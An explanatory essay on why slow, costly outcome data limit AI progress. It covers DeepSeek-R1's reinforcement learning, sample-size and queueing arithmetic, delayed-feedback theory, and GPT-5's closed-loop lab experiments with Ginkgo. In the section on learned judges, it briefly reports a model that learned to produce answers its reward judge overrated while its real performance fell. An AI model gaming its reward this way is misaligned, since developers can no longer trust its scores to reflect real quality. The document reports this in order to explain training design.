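# The cost and delay of collecting real-world outcome data, and how they limit AI progress

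## What outcome data are and how AI systems learn from them

Outcome data are records that link a decision or action to what happened in the world afterwards. Companies that train general-purpose AI models use these data to train a system and to check whether its advice was good. A programmer can get an outcome record within seconds, at almost no cost, by running a program to see whether it works. A drug company may wait years and spend millions of dollars for one, and a law firm may never learn whether different advice would have served its client better. This difference is often used to explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in medicine, manufacturing or law.

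### Four records of one decision

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest treatments. A patient comes in with high blood pressure, and the system recommends drug A. The doctor disagrees and prescribes drug B. Some weeks later, a panel of specialists reviews the file and rates the system's recommendation four out of five. A year after the visit, a nurse measures the patient's blood pressure again and notes that the patient has had a minor stroke.

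The doctor's prescription is demonstration data, a record of how people do a task, whether or not anyone knows the result. The panel's score is an expert judgement. Only the nurse's note, joined to the prescription, is outcome data, and the year that passed before anyone could use it is the feedback delay. Because the patient took drug B, her stroke is evidence about the doctor's choice, but hardly any evidence about the recommendation that the panel rated. One stroke also does not show that drug B was a mistake, since some patients have strokes on any drug. Drawing a conclusion requires many such records and a fair way of comparing patients on A with patients on B.

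A model trained on doctors' prescriptions learns to prescribe as doctors do, including their errors. Such demonstrations are still valuable, and there is now a trade in them. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, by seanzcai, distinguishes recordings of real work, down to the keystroke, from "contrived" data that hired experts produce on staged tasks. It argues that contrived data gets worse the further the experts are from their actual jobs, especially where results are hard to verify. This is plausible, but seanzcai has a commercial interest in the trade and gives no measurements. Even a perfect recording of a doctor's screen during a consultation doesn't show what happens to the patient over the next year.

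Expert judgements arrive sooner than outcomes, and a panel can rate a recommendation that nobody followed. Some developers have experts write their criteria down beforehand as a rubric, a list against which a person or a model scores each answer. But the expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, call this "prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that it limits a system's performance, because the system cannot discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They accept human feedback that reports a consequence. For example, a patient's report of how bad her headache is after taking a drug counts as an outcome in a way that a specialist's forecast of it does not.

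### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, or reward. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as running a program's tests. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published language model. The model's developers replaced the learned judge that had scored its answers with a simple function that gives a fixed number of points for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

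DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to follow the procedure for one model, R1-Zero:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, and writes 16 separate attempts.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the attempted code against prepared tests, and assigns a score *r*. (The program also scores whether the attempt keeps to the required format, and adds the two scores with equal weight.)
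3. The algorithm works out how each attempt did relative to the other 15: *A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 scores) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores.
4. It changes the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, and moves on to other questions.

Ignoring the format score, if four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it sometimes gets right. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the lack of correct attempts as a critical challenge on difficult questions, and cites an earlier method that discards any question without a successful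 attempt.

The procedure needs many attempts because each score carries so little information. R1-Zero's answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and the check returned little more than a yes or a no for the whole answer. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* points out that a "no" doesn't show how to get to a "yes". The essay originally assumed that developers would also have to grade the intermediate steps. A note added some weeks later retracted this because DeepSeek had shown that scoring the final result was enough.

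It was enough given a very large number of scores. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. Its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used 512 processors for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek-AI estimated that it cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price, or just under four cents per attempt. The model produced its attempts in 650 rounds of 8,192, each lasting about 18 minutes. On the same schedule, the treatment system would need 8,192 patients per round and would have to wait a year for each round's outcomes, so the 650 rounds would take 650 years.

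Nobody would train a medical system that way, and the comparison somewhat exaggerates the obstacle. Developers can use past patient records without waiting for new outcomes, and some useful training runs are much smaller. The standard settings in *Tulu 3* called for 100,000 attempts on about 30,000 prompts, which was enough to improve scores on the targeted tests. But where checks are cheap, developers have tended to use more. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192 with 16 attempts per sample, on tasks ranging from mathematics to office work.

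A second model can be trained to imitate the expert panel and assign the scores. Developers do this for qualities such as helpfulness, but too much training against these scores can make a model worse. When DeepSeek-AI trained a model against a learned judge of helpfulness, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. The model had learned to produce answers that the judge overrated. For the final version of R1, the developers therefore used such preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for using verifiable rewards throughout. Answers to every prompt in the training set could be checked unambiguously, so no noisy judge was necessary.

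However, a reward can be called "verifiable" even if nobody has checked the result in the world. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to medicine, law, economics and dozens of other subjects. A language model judged whether each attempt at a question matched an expert's written answer, using a bank of 638,000 college examination questions. The best model reached 31.2% on held-out questions, against 24.2% with rigid answer-matching under the same training algorithm. So developers can have verifiable rewards in medicine today, but these rewards measure agreement with an examiner. In the blood pressure case, a system could learn from them which drug textbooks recommend, but the training would include no information about what happened to any patient.

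### Which tasks are easy to train on

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes a general rule for which tasks suit this kind of training. The "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality with little noise, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

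Wei's own examples include programming problems with prepared tests. The other columns below apply the conditions to slower kinds of check, and their entries are rough judgements. An assay is a laboratory test that measures a property of a sample, such as how strongly a compound binds to a protein.

| Condition | Program's tests | Laboratory assay | Drug trial | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes, if the tests cover what users need | Mostly, for the property measured | Yes, once the trial's measure of success is fixed | Weak: a verdict settles who won, not whether the advice was good |
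| Fast checking | Seconds | Hours to weeks | Often years | Months to years |
| Checking at scale | Thousands at once | Depends on equipment and material | Poor: every comparison needs patients | Poor: each dispute runs once |
| Low noise | Good, apart from faulty tests | Fair: repeat measurements differ | Poor for one patient, good for a large group | Poor: judge, evidence and settlement all intervene |
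| Graded quality | Share of tests passed | Yes, a measured quantity | Yes, size of the effect | Partly, through the sum awarded |

The drug trial gives results that people can agree are true and that measure degrees of quality. However, it is slow and hard to scale. More money can pay for more hospitals to enrol patients at once, but a one-year result still takes a year. A lawsuit is a worse source of outcome data. Even if verdicts were free and instant, they would be a poor reward for training an AI system, because a good argument can lose and most of a lawyer's work never reaches a judge.

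Some real-world outcome data arrive quickly. Educating Silicon ranks fields by how fast and cheap their feedback is, and puts advertising clicks and purchases near the fast, cheap end. Companies have trained systems on these real-world outcomes for years. Chemistry, surgery and law are among the fields where data cost more and take longer to collect.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. A hospital's old records are like an incomplete answer key, because each record shows what happened after the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened after the alternative.

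"Law" is too strong a word for the evidence. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to check. But he also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. His explanation of why easy checking helps is more convincing. Fast, clean checks let a developer make many well-informed adjustments to a model, and Wei thinks this speed of iteration is why the digital world has progressed so much faster than the physical one. His example of something slow to check is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a population.

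### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, models are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human-made data, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries that no human has made. They conclude that further progress must come from data that a system generates by acting and observing the consequences, with "grounded" rewards, meaning rewards that arise from the environment. If they are right, developers will be less able to avoid slow outcomes by using other training data.

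Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then produced a hundred million more using feedback from a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems have since far exceeded. For the physical world, they imagine a health assistant that would follow its user for months through a wearable device, with rewards based on resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A science agent's reward might be based on measured carbon dioxide. The user would state a goal, and the system would choose and weigh the signals that fit it. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

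The successes that Silver and Sutton cite come almost entirely from games, simulators and formal mathematics, where feedback is immediate. They concede that older game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended, real-world ones. They expect this to change because today's models can act through ordinary software and because, in their view, the world has plenty of signals to learn from, such as profit, exam results and crop yields. But these signals can be slow to arrive. A field, for example, gives one yield per harvest. The health assistant avoids the delay by using heart rate and sleep in place of later illness, which works only to the extent that they predict it. Near the end of the paper, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, and write that this may act as "a natural brake" on the pace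 at which AI improves itself.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who say that AI lacks data can mean quite different things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether AI progress could become self-accelerating, uses a distinction that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- A shortage of quantity means too few examples of a kind that the developer already has, such as more coding exercises at the same level of difficulty.
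- A shortage of quality means that the examples teach the right skill but at too low a standard. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard problems would be a remedy, and so would filtering out the bad examples.
- A shortage of coverage means that the data lack some knowledge or skill altogether. The essay's examples are how to operate machines in a factory, and how to build a financial model in Excel when the developer has only finished spreadsheets.

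A hospital that has a thousand one-year results for drug B but needs fifty thousand has a quantity problem. If half of those results are guesses from a billing code, it has a quality problem. If it has ten million prescriptions but no follow-up visits, it has a coverage problem, which more prescriptions will not fix. The developer in the spreadsheet example has the opposite gap, with the end product but not the steps that led to it.

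Forethought expects coverage to be the main gap for most real-world jobs, because developers concentrate their data on AI research and related skills such as programming. It also expects the gap to close quickly once AI systems match human sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves per example. Better sample efficiency would help the hospital that has only a thousand results, but a learner that needed only ten one-year results would still have to wait a year for them unless someone had already recorded them.

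## How to estimate the cost and delay of an outcome

A year's wait does little harm to a developer who needs one batch of results. It does a great deal of harm to one who needs twenty batches, each planned in the light of the last. So the price and delay of a single result are not enough to estimate what a project will take. Five numbers give a rough answer in any field:

1. Unit cost: the money spent per usable result, including money spent on cases that yield none. If a hospital spends $4,000 on each patient it follows and one in five drops out, a usable result costs $5,000. (The dollar figures here are illustrative.)
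2. Delay: the feedback delay, from the decision to a usable result.
3. Noise: how much results vary among cases that received the same decision.
4. Number of cases: how many results it takes to tell a better decision from a worse one, given the noise.
5. Number of successive rounds: how many times someone has to see results before choosing what to try next.

The total cost is roughly the number of rounds × cases per round × unit cost. The total time is roughly the number of rounds × (time to enrol each round's cases + delay).

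### The number of cases

Suppose that 10% of a hospital's high-risk patients have a stroke or heart attack within a year, and an AI system recommends a drug that might cut this to 8%. To find out, the hospital assigns patients at random to the usual drug or the new one. A standard formula for the number of patients in each arm (each of the two groups) is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

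Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two event rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation then runs:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1636
- (0.10 − 0.08)² = 0.0004
- 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200 patients per arm

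That makes 6,400 patients in all, or $32 million at $5,000 per result, to compare two drugs once. The size of the difference matters most, because the formula squares it:

| Event rates | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 70% against 20% | 12 |
| 10% against 5% | about 430 |
| 10% against 8% | about 3,200 |
| 10% against 9% | about 13,500 |
| 1% against 0.8% | about 35,000 |

The top row is the calculation from *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment*, a study of older adults in Uganda. For the second row, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a tutorial for surgeons, gets 433 using a slightly different version of the formula. Its example is a planned comparison of repeat operations after ankle fractures. The bottom row has the same relative improvement as a drop from 10% to 8%, but the event is ten times rarer, so the hospital needs about ten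 times as many patients to see a similar number of events.

For a measured quantity, such as an assay result, the formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* uses the variance of the measurements instead of the *p*(1 − *p*) terms. If the standard deviation is twice the difference a chemist hopes to detect, she needs about 63 samples per group. If a better instrument halves the standard deviation, she needs about 16, so in a laboratory a better instrument can be worth more than extra samples. The hospital can't reduce its noise this way because the noise comes from the patients, not the measurement.

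These numbers are for one comparison at a conventional standard of proof. A model in training can learn something from weaker evidence, but it usually has more to learn, such as which drug suits which kind of patient. Analysing ten kinds of patient separately would take ten times as many cases.

### Throughput and successive rounds

Throughput is the number of results that arrive per month, and spending more can usually raise it. Adaptation means using one set of results to decide what to try next, and a longer delay slows it. In three years, a team can run 156 successive rounds of a one-week assay but can complete only one round of a trial with a two-year follow-up, regardless of how many patients it enrolls.

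Testing more cases in parallel can reduce the number of rounds needed, but it takes more cases in total. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know the highest temperature at which a coating lasts, and there are 1,024 possible answers. It could test the middle temperature, discard half of the range, and repeat, which takes 10 rounds of one test each. It could test all 1,024 temperatures in a single round. Or it could test 31 evenly spaced temperatures and then 31 more within the gap where the coating began to fail, which takes two rounds and 62 tests.

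| Plan | Tests | Rounds | Time with one-week tests | Time with two-year tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| Two batches of 31 | 62 | 2 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| All at once | 1,023 | 1 | 1 week | 2 years |

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models this trade-off for product designers. Parallel testing is faster but takes more tests, because designers can't use one result to choose the next test. In the model, the best mix of the two depends on the cost of a test, the time it takes and what the designers already know. The coating is a favourable case because its 1,024 answers lie in order along a line, whereas nobody can lay out all possible drug molecules that way and test each one.

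High throughput combined with a long delay also means a large number of unfinished cases. Little's law, a theorem about queues that Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, traces back to his proof of 1961, gives the number:

*L* = λ*W*

*Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) states that the average number of customers in a system equals their arrival rate times their average wait. A hospital that wants 1,000 results a month with a 24-month delay must therefore have 24,000 cases in progress. If it enrols 1,250 patients a month because 250 will drop out, after a year on average, it will have 27,000 in progress. *Little's Law* (2026) explains that the law holds for any pattern of arrivals and waits if the system is stable. The law doesn't describe the first two years, when the hospital pays for follow-up but has no two-year results.

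Those unfinished cases limit the gain from adapting. Some clinical trials include planned early checks so the organisers can stop once the answer is clear and spare the remaining patients. Suppose such a trial recruits its 6,400 patients evenly over 24 months and schedules a check for when half of the one-year outcomes are in. The first half of the patients have joined by month 12, and their outcomes are complete at month 24, just as the last patient joins, so stopping then spares nobody. This fits the rule of thumb that *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size re-estimation* (2026) takes from earlier studies, that a delay longer than half the recruitment period can eliminate the efficiency gain.

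Recruiting faster makes this worse. If recruitment took 12 months, the same check would come six months after the last patient joined. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) simulated trials that test several treatments side by side and found that faster recruitment led to substantially more "pipeline" participants, people already enrolled whose outcomes came too late to affect the decision.

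### How much one result teaches

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the chance of success is *p*, the average information in a result is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is one bit. At *p* = 0.01 it is about 0.08 bits, because 99 out of 100 results are expected failures. A success gives 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares this with showing the model the right answer, which gives it −log₂ *p* bits every time, or 6.6 bits at *p* = 0.01. Demonstrations are therefore most valuable while the model still fails at nearly everything.

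Noise makes the hospital's position worse than these figures suggest. If half of the patients take each drug and the event rates are 10% on one and 8% on the other, one patient's outcome carries about 0.44 bits of information. Nearly all of that is about the patient, and only about 0.0009 bits are about the drug, so the hospital needs roughly 1,100 patients to get one bit about the drug.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, uses the one-bit limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) to argue that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train language models. He compares it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. There are about 100,000 possible tokens, so each one can provide up to 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that each still provides about 3 bits late in training. In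 reinforcement learning with a pass or fail at the end, a model may write 10,000 tokens and get less than one bit of information. On tasks that take a person an hour or two, he thinks it may write a million tokens. He concludes that the information available per hour of training has fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and expects the gap to widen as tasks get longer. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model learning to run month-long projects would get only a single bit from each.

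Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what models learn, not measurements of it. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit of information, and that much of what pre-training teaches is worthless to users. His best guess is that reinforcement learning has still worked so well because it produces depth in the trained tasks, though without the breadth that came from pre-training.

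*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), by a blogger who initially agreed with Ord, observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. The post argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are all about success at the task, which is what the developer wants. Most of the bits in pre-training are about the wording of sentences, and they drown out the useful ones. If only the amount of information mattered, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should work better than reinforcement learning, because every token then provides information. According to the post, it works worse.

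Experiments support this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems while allowing only 13 adjustable numbers to change. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions under the same restriction raised it to 83%. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly reports that training small add-on modules worked as well as training the full model in a reinforcement learning run that could have supplied at most 320,000 bits.

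So a small amount of information can greatly improve a model, but the models in these experiments were already good. The model in the 13-parameter experiment solved three quarters of the problems before training, and Morris and colleagues note that pre-training may have exposed models in its family to similar problems. The 2026 blog post acknowledges that reinforcement learning can't teach a model a language from scratch and needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. The critics' view on this is close to the one in Ord's essay, but a second claim of his is less settled. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends,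 replies that this estimate rests on little data.

Ord's argument is about computation, which hospitals seldom lack. A model could write a million tokens about each patient at modest cost, but each patient would still provide only one outcome per year. The replies to Ord suggest that a developer in a slow field could teach a model most of what it needs from textbooks and old records, and save the scarce outcomes for the last adjustments. However, the mathematics experiments checked answers with almost no noise. At 0.0009 bits per patient, collecting a few hundred useful bits would take several hundred thousand patients.

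### What the theory of delayed feedback proves

A branch of mathematics called online learning studies how well any learner can do when it must keep making decisions before the results of earlier ones arrive. It measures performance by regret, which is the total reward the best single option would have earned minus the total the learner earned.

*R*ₙ = max over options *a* of Σ *r*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ)

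The sums run over *n* decisions, where *a*ₜ is the option chosen at decision *t* and *r*ₜ is its reward. If 920 of 1,000 patients would have stayed well on the better drug, and 905 stayed well under the hospital's actual choices, the regret is 15.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how delay affects regret in two kinds of problem. In a stochastic problem, each option's results come from a fixed distribution, as with a drug whose effects don't change over the years. Their method stores results as they arrive and feeds them to an ordinary learner one at a time. Delay then adds a penalty:

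regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ*G*ᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best one, and *G*ᵢ is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for that option at any one time. Little's law estimates *G*ᵢ. With 24,000 cases in progress and a difference of 0.02, the penalty is at most 480 additional strokes and heart attacks, however long the hospital continues. That is small when spread over a million patients, but a hospital treating 1,000 patients a month would need 83 years to treat that many.

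An adversarial problem has no fixed distribution, and the results may change in the worst way for the learner. Joulani and colleagues handle delayed results in such problems by running several copies of a learner. Each copy waits for the result of its last decision before deciding again. With *G* results outstanding there are *G* + 1 copies, and each learns from only its share of the cases. For a typical learner whose regret grows with √*n*, this multiplies the regret by √(*G* + 1), so 15 outstanding results would quadruple it.

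Joulani and colleagues' proof that the multiplication is unavoidable covers only the case where the learner later finds out how every option would have done. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) studied the more realistic case where the learner sees only the chosen option's result, and found that delay does less harm than the earlier bound implied. With *K* options, a delay of *d* decisions and *T* total decisions, the best achievable regret is of order √((*K* + *d*)*T*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 options and a delay of 100 decisions, that is about 14√*T*, compared with 10√*T* without delay and 100√*T* under the earlier bound.

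A learner may also not need to follow every pending case. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) shows that, with a fixed delay, tracking on the order of *K*/log *K* cases is enough to match the best possible growth rate of regret. In other problems, regret proportional to the delay is unavoidable, even without noise. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) gives an example where the delay is itself the loss, as when a treatment is judged by how many weeks recovery takes. The best option would give its result at once, but there are so many options that the learner probably won't try it before the first slow result arrives.

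### Tracing a late result to one decision

Joulani and colleagues assume that each result arrives with a label showing which decision it belongs to, but often it doesn't. A doctor may have changed a patient's dose at each of six visits in the year before a stroke, and the record doesn't show which change mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

*Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2021) shows how much the missing labels increase regret. In its adversarial setting, the effect of each decision spreads over the following rounds, and the learner sees only the combined total from all decisions. The best achievable regret is then of order √((*d* + 1)*KT*), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example with 100 options and a delay of 100 decisions, this brings the regret back up to about 100√*T*, seven times what it would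 be with labelled results.

Language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. DeepSeek's method gave every token in an attempt the same credit. More precise methods exist, such as *IAPO* (2026), which estimates how much each token contributed to a correct answer. Equal credit still works because the model makes many attempts at each question. Morris and colleagues explain that whatever helps turns up more often in the successful attempts, while irrelevant differences cancel out. A hospital can't average over attempts in this way because it can't repeat the same patient's year.

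The hospital can randomise each decision separately, so that the doses at the first and second visits vary independently across patients. Medical researchers do something similar in factorial trials, which test two treatments on the same people. Each patient's outcome then helps answer two questions, although the treatments can interfere with each other. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes how planners average the event rates over patients with and without the other treatment. If the other treatment halves the number of strokes and heart attacks, the rates being compared fall from 10% and 8% to 7.5% and 6%, and the hospital needs about 4,400 patients per arm instead of 3,200.

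It can also record more than the final result. *bits per sample* gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company, who learned most of what she knows from what she saw along the way and very little from whether her last company succeeded or failed. For the hospital, this would mean recording blood pressure, side effects and missed doses after each visit. These records can show that a dose change had no effect, long before anyone has a stroke.

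## Collecting results from laboratory experiments

A developer can pay someone to produce laboratory results on request, unlike outcomes such as strokes or court verdicts. The work done before and after the measurement largely determines what the developer gets for the money.

### From a question to a usable record

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture that contains the contents of broken-open cells, so nobody has to grow living cells to produce each protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a search for cheaper mixtures by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories. Their test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much of it a mixture has made. Getting from a proposed mixture to a usable record took six kinds of work:

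1. Assay development. Staff adjusted the method until repeats agreed. At first, repeats of the same mixture could vary by more than 40% of their average. Staff diluted some stock solutions, changed others that formed solid particles, and brought the typical variation down to 17%. This cut the number of repeats needed by a factor of more than five.
2. Materials. Staff grew bacteria overnight, fermented them in five-litre vessels, broke them open and spun out the debris to make lysate, the liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. An outside company produced the DNA.
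3. Execution. Robots filled the 384 small wells of a plastic plate with 20 microlitres each, and the plate usually sat at 30 °C for 20 hours.
4. Measurement. An instrument read the brightness of each well, and software converted it to grams of protein per litre.
5. Repeats and controls. Each mixture took up four wells, so a plate tested 78 mixtures in 312 wells. The other 72 held known amounts of protein and control reactions.
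6. Data entry. Software joined each reading to its recipe. In later rounds it also passed on the actual incubation time, reagent lot numbers and any dispensing errors.

The ingredients were a small part of the cost. At the best earlier recipe's price of $1,676 per litre, they cost about 3.4 cents per well, or 13 cents for a mixture tested four times. This excludes plates, machines and staff. The ingredients for one well cost about as much as one of R1-Zero's attempts at a mathematics problem, but the result took most of a day. Ginkgo now sells access to its automated laboratory from $39 per run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

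Making a new solid material can take longer. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that large databases of calculations list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, an inexpensive and fast method, and held some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to improve them. They then identified each product by X-ray diffraction, which shows how its atoms are arranged. Only three of the 34 attempts clearly produced a previously unreported compound with a structure predicted to be stable. At that rate, each new material takes about 11 attempts. The failures are also outcome data, so nearly all 34 results could be used to train a model to predict which compounds will form.

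### How a closed loop chooses the next batch

In closed-loop experimentation, a model chooses experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. People set the goal and the limits, such as which ingredients the model may use. The first batch usually covers a wide range of options. After each batch, the model updates its predictions for untested options, and the cycle continues until the money runs out or the results stop improving.

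A common method for choosing the next batch is Bayesian optimisation. For every untested option *x*, a statistical model gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), which is larger for options unlike any already tested. A simple rule then gives each option a score:

score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

The number κ sets how much the search favours uncertain options. With κ = 1, three possible mixtures might score as follows (the figures are invented, in grams of protein per litre):

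| Mixture | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The program picks mixture B, although mixture A has the higher predicted yield, because B might turn out to be much better. If the program filled a plate with the 78 highest-scoring mixtures, they might all be near-copies of B. One solution is to assume that B has already given its predicted yield, recalculate the uncertainties and choose again. Mixtures similar to B then score lower.

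Active learning is a related approach that can choose an experiment because its result would improve the model, even if a good result is unlikely. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of CAMEO, a system that maps how a material's structure changes with its composition while searching for the composition with the best properties.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo used a language model in place of such a formula. GPT-5 read the earlier results, wrote notes on what might explain them and proposed whole plates of mixtures. A checking program rejected any plate that the robots couldn't make. The goal was to lower the cost per gram of protein, and the project ran for six rounds over six months:

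| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no results or example recipes to work from |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 received the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Staff bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and a preprint describing the best existing recipe; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
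| 5 | 62 | Little changed |
| 6 | 128 | A rubric written by experts helped select the designs |

These 480 plates tested 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project ran more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, and produced almost 150,000 data points.

The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the earlier recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, and its yield was 27% higher. The cost and yield figures come from small tubes that staff filled by hand, because mixtures generally yield more protein in tubes than in the robots' plates. The $698 comes from the Jewett group's own publication, so differences between the two laboratories' lysates and techniques may account for part of the gain.

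The reduction was also only partly due to GPT-5. Cheaper reagents (the ingredients other than lysate and DNA) provided only about $34 of the $276 saving per gram. The rest came from making more protein with less lysate and DNA, which together accounted for over 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. GPT-5's mixtures raised the yield, but the standard protocol also used less lysate and DNA than Jewett's recipe, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols.

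Staff at Ginkgo and OpenAI chose the problem, prepared the materials and loaded the machines. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received the new tools and the rival recipe just as the DNA and lysate improved. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett considers the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and finds it hard to know how much his group's published work helped. GPT-5 did suggest one important change before it saw that work: replacing a costly group of ingredients with a cheaper chemical relative, a substitution that had also been central to Jewett's savings.

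The project didn't compare GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation or a human team designing the same number of plates, so it can't show whether GPT-5 searched better than either would have. It is good evidence that a language model can run a long series of valid experiments, since only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the result covers one protein in one cell-free system and that the work needed human oversight. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six reached a yield high enough to detect in a standard laboratory test.

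GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a batch and propose the next, according to Scientific American, and the six 20-hour incubations took five days in total. So most of the six months was spent on other things, such as running the plates, fixing the assay and obtaining ingredients. The first three rounds covered 242 plates in about four months, and the last three covered 238 in two months.

At 150,000 data points every six months, the laboratory would take nearly 18 years to match the 5.3 million scored attempts in R1-Zero's training. Smith and colleagues write that it produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, which may be true of a small training run.

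### The dispute over A-Lab

A closed loop also depends on interpreting its results correctly, which is harder for a new crystal than for a protein that glows. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes how it combines databases of calculated materials, recipes learned from scientific papers, active learning and software that interprets X-ray results. The paper reports that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

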